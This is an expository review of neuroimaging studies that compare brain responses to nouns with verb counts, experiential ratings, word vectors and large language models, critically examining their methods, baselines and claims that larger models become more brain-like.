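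The 2008 experiment used drawings, so its predictions may reflect how the objects looked rather than what the nouns meant. A picture of celery activates the visual system whatever the viewer knows about celery, and many of the best-predicted voxels were in visual areas. Vegetables look more like each other than like aeroplanes, so verb counts that separate food from vehicles could predict responses to shapes.

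Just and colleagues, whose team included Mitchell, repeated the experiment in 2010 with printed nouns and no drawings. The 25-verb model's accuracy on these scans was 0.67. Its success therefore doesn't depend entirely on drawings, although they may have raised the earlier accuracy of 0.77. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the researchers used the 80 most consistent voxels instead of 500.

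Their main aim was to derive the features from the brain data. Their factor analysis of the voxels found factors for shelter and eating, in addition to the ones for handling objects and word length. "Apartment", "church", "train", "house" and "airplane" scored highest on shelter. Some of the shelter voxels were within five millimetres of an area that responds when people look at pictures of buildings and landmarks.

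The labels are the researchers' interpretations, and they don't fit perfectly. "Carrot", "lettuce", "tomato" and "celery" had the highest scores for eating, but "saw" and "bee" were also in the top ten. The factors came from four participants, chosen because they had the most consistent voxels outside the visual areas. In an analysis of all eleven participants, the handling factor appeared in only five.

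To predict the brain's response to a new noun, Just and colleagues asked 14 other people to rate how strongly the noun related to each of the three meanings, and also used the word's length. This model matched two unseen nouns to their brain images with an accuracy of 0.80, while the model based on the 25 verbs scored 0.67 on the same data. The new model's accuracy was still 0.76 when the researchers estimated its weights entirely from other people's brain images.

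Word length probably contributed a good deal to these scores. In a related test, a program had to identify which of the 60 nouns a person was thinking about. Voxels linked to word length scored 0.66 on their own, higher than the voxels for any single meaning factor and almost as high as the 0.68 for all three meaning factors together. The printed nouns were therefore distinguishable partly by how they looked on the screen.

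Just and colleagues suggested that the 2008 verbs had worked because they covered the same three factors, with "taste" and "eat" for eating, "lift" and "push" for handling, and "enter" and "open" for shelter. The 25 verb counts explained 59 to 70% of the variation in the nouns' scores on these factors. However, 25 random predictors fitted to 60 nouns would explain about 42% on average, so the verb counts improved on chance by less than those percentages suggest.

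### Better vectors or better scans

By 2013 many teams had tried to improve on the verbs, with small gains. Bullinaria and Levy asked whether the word vectors or the scans were limiting progress. They built their vectors from 10,000 context words instead of 25 verbs, using counts from a two-billion-word collection of web pages. For each context word, they measured how much more often it appeared right next to the noun than chance would predict.

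They tested each set of vectors by having a program sort the 60 nouns into clusters and measuring how well the clusters matched the twelve categories, with 1 as a perfect score. Their vectors scored 0.83, the 25 verbs 0.47 and the brain images 0.43. Much of the error in their vectors came from ambiguous nouns, such as "saw" and "bear", whose counts included uses with other meanings. After they replaced these and other problem words, their vectors clustered perfectly.

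Bullinaria and Levy then built artificial brain data with adjustable signal strength. When the signal was strong, the same kind of regression matched nouns from different categories almost perfectly. On the real scans, the same vectors reached 0.86 for nouns from different categories and 0.62 for nouns from the same category. The researchers concluded that vectors for unambiguous concrete nouns were already "operating nearly perfectly" and that the quality of the fMRI data was the main limit.

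More repetitions would not have helped much. Accuracy on the real scans improved little after the first three or four of the six showings, and the later showings were less useful than the early ones. Bullinaria and Levy suspected that tiredness and movement were the cause, since participants had to lie still for over an hour.

The evidence for the quality of the vectors is weaker than the evidence about the scans, because vectors can sort nouns into twelve broad categories while badly misjudging how celery differs from lettuce. The short list of nouns was also a limit. In a simulation with noise-free brain data derived from word vectors, 60 nouns were too few for the regression to learn distinctions within categories, while several hundred gave nearly perfect scores. With noise similar to that in real scans, accuracy within categories levelled off at about 0.65 by 300 nouns when each noun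 was scored separately.

The 25 verbs remained hard to beat on these data. Abnar and colleagues later tested them against seven other sets of vectors, including word2vec and GloVe, and the verbs did slightly better on average, according to *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness* (2020). Another review, *Data-driven models and computational tools for neurolinguistics* (2020), describes a similar result for vectors derived from a network of word relations, which beat the verbs for three of the nine participants but not on average. One would expect these results if noise in the scans hides the differences between good and mediocre vectors.

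### Photographs against text

A text model can learn only what people write about objects, and people may rarely mention that celery is long and ridged. In a 2013 study, Anderson and colleagues therefore built models from photographs. Their program broke thousands of labelled pictures into small patches, grouped similar patches into "visual words" and counted how often each one occurred in pictures of a given object. Across the whole brain, the photograph model of the objects themselves correlated at 0.17 with the 2008 scans, compared with 0.13 for text. Adding text to the photograph models generally improved the match.

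Since the participants had been looking at drawings, this was weak evidence that thinking about an object involves picturing it. In 2015, Anderson, Bruni and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Reading visually embodied meaning from the brain*, using scans that Just and colleagues had taken while people read printed words. They built the image model from 17,765 photographs and predicted that it would match brain activity best in areas that process how objects look, while the text model would match it best in areas linked to language and general knowledge.

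The results mostly supported the predictions. In two visual regions of the left hemisphere, the image model had the higher correlation in all eight versions of the analysis, which varied the number of voxels and compared either nouns or categories. The text model matched better in the left middle temporal gyrus in all seven versions where either model had a significant correlation. The predictions failed in the precuneus and posterior cingulate, two neighbouring regions near the midline, where the text model matched better in only one of seven versions.

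The researchers also tried to label ten brain patterns, one per category, by finding the arrangement of labels that best matched a model's distances. With the image model on one visual area, they got eight out of ten right using 400 voxels but no more than two using 50, 100 or 200. When they used the image model for visual areas and the text model for the others, they got seven or eight right every time. Brain responses to a printed noun therefore seem to include some information about what the object looks like, which photographs capture better than this text model did. But the participants had spent three seconds thinking about each object's properties, and people who read "celery" in passing may not picture it.

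### What 25 counts can show about meaning

Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the result (2008) quoted the team as believing that it had found "a number of the basic building blocks" of meaning in the brain. In the paper, the team more cautiously presented the success of the verbs as support for the idea that the brain's representations of concrete nouns are partly grounded in sensing and movement, and acknowledged that a causal theory was still far off.

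The most serious challenge to that reading is a control experiment in which Bullinaria and Levy replaced the verb counts with random numbers, arranged so that nouns in the same category had similar values and nouns in different categories did not. For pairs of nouns from different categories, these random features scored 0.81, the same as the 25 verbs. For pairs from the same category, they were at chance while the verbs scored 0.60, but only 120 of the 1,770 pairs are from the same category. Over all pairs, the random features would score about 0.79, almost the same as the verbs. The overall accuracy could therefore come entirely from information about which nouns share a category.

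The test on new categories is better evidence for the verbs. Random features would not help a model trained without vegetables to predict "celery", whereas the verbs link celery to other nouns that occur with "eat" and "taste". An accuracy of 0.70 on this test suggests that the counts capture relations between categories. But some of the generalisation could come from resemblances between the drawings, which this test alone can't rule out. Anderson and colleagues point out that buildings and vehicles share hard edges and windows, and that animals, insects and clothes share curves and limb-like parts.

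It is also unclear whether sensory and motor verbs were essential. The 115 random word sets did worse, but most sets of 25 random words have little to do with objects like hammers and celery. In 2010, Devereux, Kelly and Korhonen extracted properties of objects from text automatically, without hand-picking any verbs, and predicted the brain images about as well. The verbs may have worked because they were relevant to the 60 objects, as many other words would be.

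Even a perfect score would not show that the 25 counts amount to an understanding of celery. They record that people write "celery" near "eat", and the information about which voxels go with "eat" came from the participants' brains. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) raises a further objection to this kind of research, arguing that it makes no sense to call an activity pattern a "semantic representation" without specifying which brain mechanisms use it and for what task. Researchers can use a pattern to tell celery from an aeroplane even if the brain does not use the difference.

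## Three hundred nouns and three kinds of information

Sixty nouns in twelve categories could not show why a model matches the brain, because random features that marked little more than the category did almost as well as the 25 verbs. A longer and more varied list makes it easier to separate the possible reasons. For *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021) scanned people reading 524 nouns over two experiments. They compared the distances between nouns in brain activity with the distances in six models, each built from one of three kinds of information. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2022, and researchers have since tested transformer models, the family that includes BERT and Llama, on the nouns from the second experiment.

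### What a plate is like

Which noun is most similar to "plate" depends on the kind of similarity, as Fernandino explains for general readers in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *The Stuff of Thought is the Stuff of Experience*. By category, a plate is closer to a spatula than to a frisbee, since plates and spatulas are kitchenware and a frisbee is a toy. In look and feel, a plate is closer to a frisbee. In writing, the word "plate" appears with "table" more often than with "spatula" or "frisbee".

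Taxonomic information covers which category a thing belongs to and how categories relate to each other. It suits an old theory that the brain stores each concept as an abstract symbol, with no trace of sight or touch, like the zeros and ones in a computer. Experiential information covers how people perceive a thing, use it and feel about it. In the corresponding theory, a concept is a condensed record of such experiences, so thinking of an apple partly reactivates the experience of its colour, taste and weight. Distributional information comes from the words that appear around a word, and some researchers have proposed that the brain keeps track of this too.

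The three kinds of information are hard to separate. The words "cow" and "horse" both occur near "barn" and "farmer", and the animals share a category and look and smell somewhat alike. A brain that stored only one of the three would still represent cows and horses similarly.

### Two lists of nouns

Study 1 had eight participants and 300 nouns, which ranged from "elephant", "kitchen" and "comb" to "hurricane", "fate" and "hygiene". Study 2 had 36 new participants and 320 nouns. Half were objects, with 40 each of animals, foods and plants, tools, and vehicles. The other half were events, with 40 each of social events, acts of communication, sounds, and negative events. The two lists had 96 nouns in common.

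Each noun appeared for half a second. The participant then pressed one of three buttons to rate how often they came across the thing or event in daily life, from "rarely or never" to "often". They rated every noun six times, in a new random order each time, over three sessions on separate days. The researchers chose this task because answering requires knowing what the word means, but the question doesn't direct attention to colour, use or any other particular property. In the 2008 and 2010 experiments, participants instead spent several seconds listing properties to themselves.

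For the main analysis, the researchers used the voxels that 120 earlier imaging studies of word meaning had most consistently found active. This "semantic network" is spread over frontal, temporal and parietal areas, mostly on the left. The researchers also tested individual areas. In Study 1 they averaged the participants' RDMs and tested the results by shuffling the noun labels. Study 2 had enough people for a test across participants as well.

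### Six models

Two of the models are taxonomic. WordNet, which Carota and colleagues also used, is a tree of categories with "entity" at the top. Fernandino and colleagues calculated the similarity of two nouns as twice the depth of their closest shared category, divided by the sum of the nouns' depths. As a made-up example, if "plate" and "spatula" were both ten steps from the top and their closest shared category were seven steps down, their similarity would be 14/20, or 0.7, and their distance 0.3.

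The Categorical model covers only the categories on the list. For Study 1, it had 19 categories in a hierarchy. Artefacts, for example, were divided into musical instruments, vehicles and others. For Study 2, it had the eight categories the researchers had used to pick the nouns, grouped into objects and events.

The two experiential models use ratings that Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) published in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*. Volunteers on a crowd-work website rated how relevant each of 65 aspects of experience was to a word, from 0 to 6, and the researchers averaged the answers (Tong, Binder and colleagues, 2021, *A Distributed Network for Multimodal Experiential Representation of Concepts*). Exp48 keeps the 48 aspects that concern perception, movement, space, time, cause and value, such as colour, shape, how easy the thing is to handle and how pleasant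 it is. SM8 keeps only eight: the five senses and actions with the hand, foot and mouth. "Apple" scores high on vision, touch, taste, hand actions and mouth actions, and low on hearing, smell and foot actions.

The distributional models are word2vec and GloVe, which had done best in an earlier comparison of text models against human behaviour.

Exp48 matched the semantic network best in both studies, significantly better than each of the other five models. Those five didn't differ significantly from each other in Study 1. The larger Study 2 separated them further, with SM8 second, ahead of all the non-experiential models, then the Categorical model, then WordNet, word2vec and GloVe. The experiential models also had significantly higher correlations than the taxonomic and distributional ones in 28 of the 30 individual areas tested in Study 2, and no taxonomic or distributional model did significantly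 better in any area.

These correlations are all small because the data are noisy. In Study 2, the lower end of the noise ceiling, averaged over the individual areas, was 0.17 for events and 0.14 for objects. With 36 participants, this implies that even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.2 with one person's RDM.

### Borrowed matches

Word2vec also matched the brain, though less well than Exp48. This could mean that the brain holds some distributional information, about which words occur together, alongside a larger amount of experiential information. But if people use similar sentences to write about things they experience similarly, word2vec's distances would resemble the brain's even if the brain stored only experiential information.

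Partial correlation can tell these two cases apart. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Exp48 correlates with the brain at 0.20 and with word2vec at 0.50. If word2vec is related to the brain only through what it shares with Exp48, it should correlate with the brain at 0.50 × 0.20, or 0.10, and its partial correlation after controlling for Exp48 should be zero. Exp48 would still have a partial correlation of 0.17 after controlling for word2vec, so it would contain information about the brain's distances that word2vec lacks.

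Over the whole list in each study, Exp48 was the only model with a significant partial correlation after the researchers controlled for the other five. When they compared the models in pairs, none of the others had a measurable correlation left after they controlled for Exp48, but Exp48 kept its correlation whichever model they controlled for. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023) reports that Exp48 explained an additional 17% of the explainable variance beyond what word2vec or GloVe explained.

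Study 1 tested its partial correlations by shuffling labels, a method that Guillot and Rousset found too lenient. Study 2 partly addresses this weakness, because Exp48 was also the only model to pass a test of consistency across the 36 participants, which involves no shuffling.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without Exp48 to test the eight sensory and motor ratings (SM8) on their own. In Study 1, SM8 kept a clear correlation after controlling for the taxonomic and distributional models. The Categorical model kept a weaker one, and WordNet, word2vec and GloVe kept none. In Study 2, SM8 and the Categorical model together accounted for everything the models could explain, with SM8 significantly ahead. But when the researchers compared SM8 separately with WordNet, word2vec and GloVe in Study 1, each of the three explained something that SM8 did not. A good part of Exp48's advantage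 therefore comes from aspects of experience other than the senses and movement, such as space, time and whether something is pleasant.

### Objects and events

It made sense to test the two halves of the Study 2 list separately. Fernandino writes in *Shared neural representation of events and objects* that brain damage can affect one kind of knowledge and largely spare others, and that an injury to the posterior superior temporal sulcus may make it hard to think about common actions and events. The brain might also store "hammer" in terms of touch and movement but "election" in terms of words, since people can't touch an election.

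Exp48 had the highest correlation for both objects and events. For objects, no other model's correlation remained after controlling for Exp48. For events, SM8 and GloVe each kept a weak but significant correlation, and only SM8's remained when the researchers controlled for all the other models together. So if distributional information contributes independently in these data, it is more likely to do so for events, which would make sense if people learn about many events by hearing and reading about them.

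All the models except WordNet had considerably higher correlations for events than for objects in almost every area, because the brain's distances varied more among events and so gave the models more variation to predict. Social events and acts of communication, in particular, produced patterns that closely resembled others of their own kind. WordNet did worse, probably because its tree is shallower for events, which leaves its distances less room to vary. The average depth is 8.1 for events and 10.6 for objects.

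### How much of the code is experience

The 2021 version of the paper concludes that the brain's representation of concepts "primarily encodes information about features of experience". Fernandino's summary for general readers goes further and declares that "Plato and Descartes were dead wrong". In January 2022, Fernandino, Tong and colleagues posted a revision under the same title, which claims only that these representations rest "at least in part" on experiential information. The data support this weaker claim better, for several reasons.

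For Study 1, Fernandino and colleagues built 18 versions of the Categorical model, kept the one that best matched the brain data, and then compared it with the other models on the same data. This inflated the Categorical model's score, because the best of 18 versions always matches partly by luck. Exp48 still scored higher without such selection, so the comparison was, if anything, biased against the researchers' conclusion. However, the procedure weakens the evidence in favour of categories. In Study 1, the Categorical model beat SM8 in the left inferior frontal gyrus and kept a partial correlation when Exp48 was absent, and luck may have contributed to both results. Study 2 used only one version, but the researchers had chosen the nouns as typical members of the model's eight categories, which favoured the model.

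The human ratings are a bigger problem. A volunteer rating how much taste matters to "celery" draws on what they know about celery, and the person in the scanner uses the same kind of knowledge. Exp48 and the brain data therefore both come from people thinking about what words mean, whereas word2vec is trained only on text. Exp48's lead over word2vec could be due as much to the source of its numbers as to the kind of information in them. The ratings also don't come purely from experience, because volunteers can rate a food they have only read about. Fernandino and Conant acknowledge that some researchers doubt the experiential account because people born with a sensory or motor impairment show no obvious gaps in their knowledge of word meanings.

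Partial correlation can't settle this, because it doesn't distinguish a different kind of information from a cleaner measure of the same kind. Suppose the brain's distances reflect only overall similarity in meaning, which correlates with them at 0.2. Suppose the Exp48 ratings correlate with this similarity at 0.9 and word2vec at 0.6, and that their errors are unrelated. Exp48 would then correlate with the brain at 0.18 and word2vec at 0.12. Controlling for Exp48 would cut word2vec's correlation to 0.03, while Exp48's would remain at 0.14 after controlling for word2vec. These results would look much like the real ones, although experience would have no special role.

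Fernandino and Conant tried to answer this objection with an experiment on semantic priming, the effect by which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. Thirty-one people decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. Each of the 210 test nouns appeared in two sessions about a week apart, each time after a different prime word shown for only 150 milliseconds. The difference in speed between the sessions showed which prime had helped more, and each model predicted that difference from how similar the primes were to the noun. The researchers tested Exp48, a second experiential model and a control model that also came from human ratings. The control model's 12 features, such as "Musicality", "Complexity" and "Dark", don't correspond clearly to any major brain system.

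The control model did worse than all the others except latent semantic analysis, the old technique that Just and colleagues had used. Once the researchers controlled for people's direct judgments of how similar the words were, Exp48 still had some predictive power but the control model had none. Exp48 was also the only model with a clearly significant partial correlation after they controlled for the best distributional model and the best taxonomic model.

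This shows that asking people for ratings is not enough to produce a good model. A well-chosen set of ratings may still have an advantage over text because it comes from human minds, since the researchers picked the 12 control features for their lack of a clear link to the brain. A fairer test would need ratings that describe meaning as fully as Exp48 does without describing experience, and such ratings are hard to imagine. The closest thing in the study was a list of properties that people came up with for each word, such as "is a mammal" or "used for cooking". This list predicted priming about as well as the other models, but had no significant correlation left after controlling for GloVe.

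Exp48 is also limited because a rating records how much colour matters to a noun but not which colour it is, so the model can't represent that a tomato and a fire engine are both red. Nor can it represent that a plate and a frisbee are both round, which was the reason for calling those two similar. Fernandino and colleagues found it surprising that such a coarse description did so well, and expect more detailed ones to do better. But the text models were also limited by their fixed vectors, and Fernandino and Conant concede that a different distributional model might explain something that Exp48 doesn't.

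The rating task may also have helped the experiential models. To judge how often they come across a plate, people may remember plates they have seen and used, which would bring experience to mind more than silent reading does. In one of two experiments by Tong and colleagues, 19 people read 242 words and thought about their meanings, occasionally choosing which of two other words was closer in meaning. The full set of 65 ratings matched brain activity in a wide network of frontal, temporal and parietal areas, so the match doesn't depend on the familiarity question. But Tong and colleagues tested no taxonomic or distributional models, so their results don't show that experiential models would still do better than those models without that question.

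### Different regions, different winners

Results were more mixed with a different task and a different set of ratings. In *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the scans they had used to compare word2vec with WordNet. While reading, the participants had pressed a button whenever they noticed a misspelling. The new experiential model used 11 ratings by 15 people, including how much a word has to do with colour, shape, the arms, the legs and strong emotion. The distributional model was GloVe, and a third model averaged the distances from the other two.

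Over all 96 words, the experiential model matched brain responses better in the left posterior inferior temporal gyrus, near the back of the brain's underside, with a mean correlation of 0.029 compared with −0.002 for GloVe. GloVe matched better in the front part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, at 0.018 compared with 0.006. Both differences were significant. Fernandino and colleagues, by contrast, found no area where a text model did significantly better than Exp48. Half of Carota and colleagues' words were verbs, their ratings covered fewer aspects of experience, and their participants had no question to answer about what they read. Any of these could explain why the two studies' results differ.

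For the 48 object nouns alone, the experiential model and the combined model matched brain activity significantly better than GloVe did in the left fusiform gyrus, angular gyrus and posterior middle temporal gyrus. For the verbs, no model did significantly better than another. Carota and colleagues conclude that both kinds of information contribute to how the brain represents meaning, with experience more important for objects.

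The evidence about the object nouns is limited. The experiential model had a mean correlation of 0.016 in the fusiform gyrus and 0.022 in the angular gyrus, compared with −0.015 and −0.008 for GloVe. GloVe's negative correlations account for about half of the gap between the models in the fusiform gyrus and about a quarter in the angular gyrus. None of the individual correlations for object nouns remained significant in any region or for any model after correction for the number of tests. The 48 nouns give only 1,128 pairs, compared with 12,720 for the 160 objects of Study 2, so Study 2 is the better guide to nouns like "hammer". Across the full list, the combined model did not significantly improve on the experiential model, which fits the finding that text adds little to Exp48.

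### People with aphasia

Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues in Pittsburgh have since tested Exp48 on people with aphasia, whose language had been damaged by a stroke. People with aphasia often struggle to find the word for something they recognise. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2026), the team scanned six people with mild to moderate aphasia and eight healthy adults while they looked at pictures of 57 things, such as a cheetah, a carrot and a harp, and silently thought of features of each. Each participant went through the whole set seven to twelve times, which provided a lot of data per person. The researchers excluded damaged tissue and looked at the same semantic network as Fernandino and colleagues. They also removed what an image-recognition program could predict from the pictures alone.

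These are the mean correlations with the participants' RDMs. The partial correlations control for the other three models:

| Model | Aphasia | Aphasia, partial | Healthy | Healthy, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp48 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| word2vec | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| WordNet | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Exp48 had the highest correlation in both groups, and its correlation was positive in all 14 people. After correction for testing four models, the result remained significant in the healthy group but not in the aphasia group. With six participants, the test that Swiderski and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.031, so a single model would fail the correction even if it matched every brain perfectly. The similar averages in the two groups are more informative than the lack of significance. They suggest that the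 relations between concepts survive when a stroke makes words hard to retrieve, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

The study replicates the experiential result with a separate team and new participants, but it uses the same ratings as Fernandino and colleagues. The task also favoured those ratings, because someone told to think of a carrot's features will probably think of its colour, taste and crunch, which are the kinds of things the volunteers rated.

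Swiderski and colleagues then used Exp48 to identify which of two pictured things a person was thinking about, in a matching test like the one from 2008. It was right 71% of the time for people with aphasia and 69% for the healthy group, where guessing would give 50%. They also tried every mixture of Exp48, word2vec and WordNet in steps of 5%. The best mixtures gave Exp48 about two thirds of the weight on average, but were no more accurate overall than Exp48 alone. Accuracy varied widely, and three of the healthy participants were close to guessing. It tended to be higher for people whose scans were more consistent. Across all 14 people, accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how well a person's RDM from half of the rounds agreed with the RDM from the other half.

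## The claim that larger models become more brain-like

Exp48 outperformed the text models word2vec and GloVe, which are far smaller than modern language models. If models become more brain-like as they grow, those results provide little evidence about how Exp48 would compare with modern models. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations* that larger models are more brain-like, and they treated this as evidence that large models have some understanding of words.

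They tested fourteen models from three families. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The six versions of BERT had 4.4 million to 336 million parameters, the four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 117 million to 1.5 billion, and the four versions of Meta's OPT had 125 million to 30 billion.

### Responses to the words of a story

Li and colleagues used three existing sets of scans, from eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, 16 who had read words and short passages, and 19 who had listened to stories. Most of this material is running text, which makes it hard to isolate the response to any single word. In the Harry Potter experiment, a new word appeared every half second but the scanner took an image only every two seconds, so each image covers about four words. The blood response to each word also lasts much longer than two seconds.

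To estimate the response to each word, the researchers averaged the images taken shortly before and after it, giving more weight to images closer in time to the word. This is called Gaussian smoothing because the weights follow a bell curve. The result is one list of voxel values for each word in the text.

They then compared these lists with the models' vectors using RSA, Procrustes analysis and ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The regression predicted each number in a word's vector from the voxels, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had predicted voxels from word features.

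### Turning one space to fit another

Procrustes analysis treats the words in each system as a cloud of points. It rotates or flips the brain's cloud until its points lie as close as possible to the model's points for the same words. Like regression, it learns a mapping from example words, but it can't stretch one feature and shrink another, because rotating or flipping a cloud leaves the distances between its points unchanged.

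In two dimensions, suppose the brain data put "hammer" at (1, 0) and "lettuce" at (0, 1), while the model puts them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise makes both words match exactly. The researcher can then apply the same turn to "saw", a word not used to find the turn. If the brain data put "saw" at (0.9, 0.3), the turn moves it to (−0.3, 0.9). If the model's nearest word to that point is "saw", at (−0.2, 0.9), the method has identified "saw" from the brain data.

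A is the table of brain responses, with one row per word, and B is the table of model vectors for the same words. The method finds the matrix Ω that minimises the sum of squared differences between AΩ and B, subject to ΩᵀΩ = I, which allows only rotations and reflections. To solve this, AᵀB is factorised in a standard way into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain only rotations and reflections and Σ contains the stretching. Dropping Σ gives Ω = UVᵀ. Both tables need the same number of columns, so Li and colleagues first compressed the wider one. They learned the mapping from 950 examples and tested it on others.

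The researchers measured precision at k (P@k). For each test word, they mapped the brain response into the model's space and listed the k nearest word vectors. P@k is the share of test words for which the correct word is on that list. In spaces with many dimensions, some vectors, known as hubs, are close to almost all the others and would appear on many lists. The researchers describe a correction that lowers the similarity between two points if either is close to many points in the other space.

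P@k is much stricter than the 2008 matching test, as Karamolegkou and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, explained in their review. Suppose that half the words are long and half are short, and that the brain data show only whether a word is long or short. In the matching test, every pair of a long and a short word would be matched correctly and the other pairs would be guesses, for a score of about 0.75. With 1,291 candidate words, the same information would raise P@10 only from a chance level of about 0.8% to about 1.5%.

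### A quarter of the words

Li and colleagues reported a P@10 of up to 25% on the Harry Potter data, which has a vocabulary of 1,291 words. They put chance at 0.7%. fastText, which resembles word2vec but also uses fragments of words, reached 6.4%. Scores rose with model size in all three model families, on all three sets of scans and with all three methods. They also rose from the early layers to the late ones without levelling off, so the researchers suggested that deeper models would match even better.

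The 25% figure is a best case, and the paper presents it too generously. One passage equates it with decoding half of all the concepts. According to another, slightly more than one word in five was correct, and slightly more than two in five were "almost" correct, meaning that the right word was among the nearest 20 to 30. The researchers counted a word as correct if it was among the nearest five or ten, because words that close tend to include synonyms and other forms of the same word. That is reasonable for a large dictionary, but a single chapter contains few synonyms for most of its words.

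The chance level is also too low a baseline. It assumes that all 1,291 words are equally likely, but the paper defines P@k over the words as they occur in the text, where "the" appears many times. The ten most common words make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of ordinary English prose. If the test words kept those proportions, a program that ignored the scans and always listed those ten words could score around 20%. FastText is a more informative baseline because it was tested on the same words with the same scoring. Its score of 6.4% suggests that the larger models do more than list common words, although their vectors may simply contain more information about how common each word is.

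The mix of words also matters because a model could do well on a chapter of a novel by capturing grammar, frequency and word length. The paper's examples include "would" and "never", which don't name anything one can see or touch. Good performance on such a chapter is therefore weak evidence that the model's representation of "hammer" resembles a person's.

Smoothing is a further problem because the estimated response to "Potter" also contains much of the response to "Harry". Words close together in the story therefore get similar brain responses whatever they mean. Words that occur together also tend to have similar vectors in a language model, so part of the match could come from the smoothing. The problem is worse if the test words are scattered among the training words, because each test word then shares most of its signal with a word used to fit the mapping.

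In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of test items can matter. They used scans of people reading passages on 24 topics. The scores of trained models fell by half when they tested their regression on entire topics left out of its training data instead of on randomly chosen sentences.

### Newman's objection

Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer had asked whether language models, without physical experience, form something like the rich mental models on which human understanding depends, and whether making them larger improves those mental models. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues suggested that the answer to both questions was yes. They added that the similarity extends "by transitivity" to computer vision models, which other work had found to resemble language models. But weak similarity doesn't carry over in this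 way. If A correlates with B at 0.5 and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

The second version, *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2024), is more cautious. Its title no longer includes the word "brain-like", and its summary describes a study of how similar the two geometries are. It uses two sets of scans instead of three, adds the fastText baseline, and discusses an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928.

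Russell argued that science tells us about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things are like in themselves. Newman replied that knowing only that some relation with a given structure exists is knowing almost nothing, because one can always define such a relation on any collection with the right number of members.

If "the model and the brain share a structure" means only that some relation among brain responses mirrors the model's distances between words, the claim is true of any brain, and of any other set with enough members. For example, a model might place "hammer" near "saw" and "dog" near "cat", and every other pair far apart. We can assign each word to one of four coins and say that two coins "go together" if their words are near each other in the model. The coins then have the same structure as the model's words, even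 though we never examined the coins. We can define a relation among brain responses in the same way.

Li and colleagues replied that they choose one relation, nearness, in advance and compare it in both systems. This comparison can fail, and even in their best case it failed for three quarters of the words. They also argued that nearness affects how the system behaves. A language model tends to treat words with nearby vectors alike when it predicts text, whereas nothing about the coins depends on which of them "go together".

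This answers the charge that the match is trivial, but the methods still allow some of the freedom of choice that Newman pointed out. RSA fits no mapping between model and brain, but the researcher still chooses the distance measure, the layer and the voxels. Procrustes analysis searches all possible rotations for the best one. Regression can also stretch, shrink and combine features, so the nearness it tests is partly constructed from the training words. Testing on new words limits this freedom, because a relation invented to fit the training words would not predict the others.

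The argument that the closeness of two word representations affects processing is stronger for language models than for the brain. Researchers can change a model's vectors and watch its predictions change. For the brain, they calculate distances between smoothed fMRI patterns, which reflect blood flow. Decoding words from these distances does not show that the brain uses them.

### Evidence for the size trend

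In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the match improves with model size, a separate question from Newman's objection about what a match means. They used RSA to compare 23 models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters with brain scans of five people, who had read 180 single words and 627 sentences across three experiments. They picked 1,000 voxels at random from each brain. They also tested the effect of alignment training, the further training on examples of good answers and on people's preferences that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot.

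These are the average correlations between the RDMs for Meta's models:

| Model | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 0.221 | 0.241 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 0.234 | 0.269 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 0.257 | 0.276 |
| LLaMA3, 8 billion | 0.254 | 0.270 |
| LLaMA3, 70 billion | 0.278 | 0.294 |

Larger size and alignment training both generally raised the scores, but the scores rose slowly with size. Making LLaMA2 ten times larger added 0.036. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, a newer model that Meta trained on far more text, scored about the same as the largest LLaMA2 without alignment training. Alignment training didn't always help, since one version of Mistral fell from 0.253 to 0.248 after it.

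The results provide little evidence about nouns. If all 807 items went into one RDM, as the method description suggests, only 5% of the pairs compare two single words, and another 35% compare a word with a sentence. Words and sentences came from separate experiments, and both readers and models process them differently. A model could therefore score well largely by separating the two groups, just as it can score well on a noun list by separating animals from tools. Larger models may simply separate words from sentences more cleanly.

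Other studies found the same trend using regression. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between brain alignment and the logarithm of model size. Vicuna with 13 billion parameters scored slightly higher (0.229) than the plain LLaMA with 33 billion (0.227), so training models to follow instructions could outweigh a difference in size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that alignment tends to improve with size and performance, though neither fully explains it. The evidence on instruction training was mixed, because one of the studies found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

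The clearest support comes from models that differ only in size. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared a family of these models, trained in the same way on the same text, with the brain's responses to speech. Larger models matched the brain's responses better. The order of their layers also agreed more closely with the order in which the brain's responses unfold, and this agreement correlated at 0.87 with the logarithm of model size.

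### Wider vectors and more layers

Larger models also have longer vectors. The smallest BERT in Li and colleagues' study gives each word 128 numbers, and the largest OPT gives it 7,168. A longer vector is more likely to contain numbers that are useful in a regression, even if training put nothing brain-like into them.

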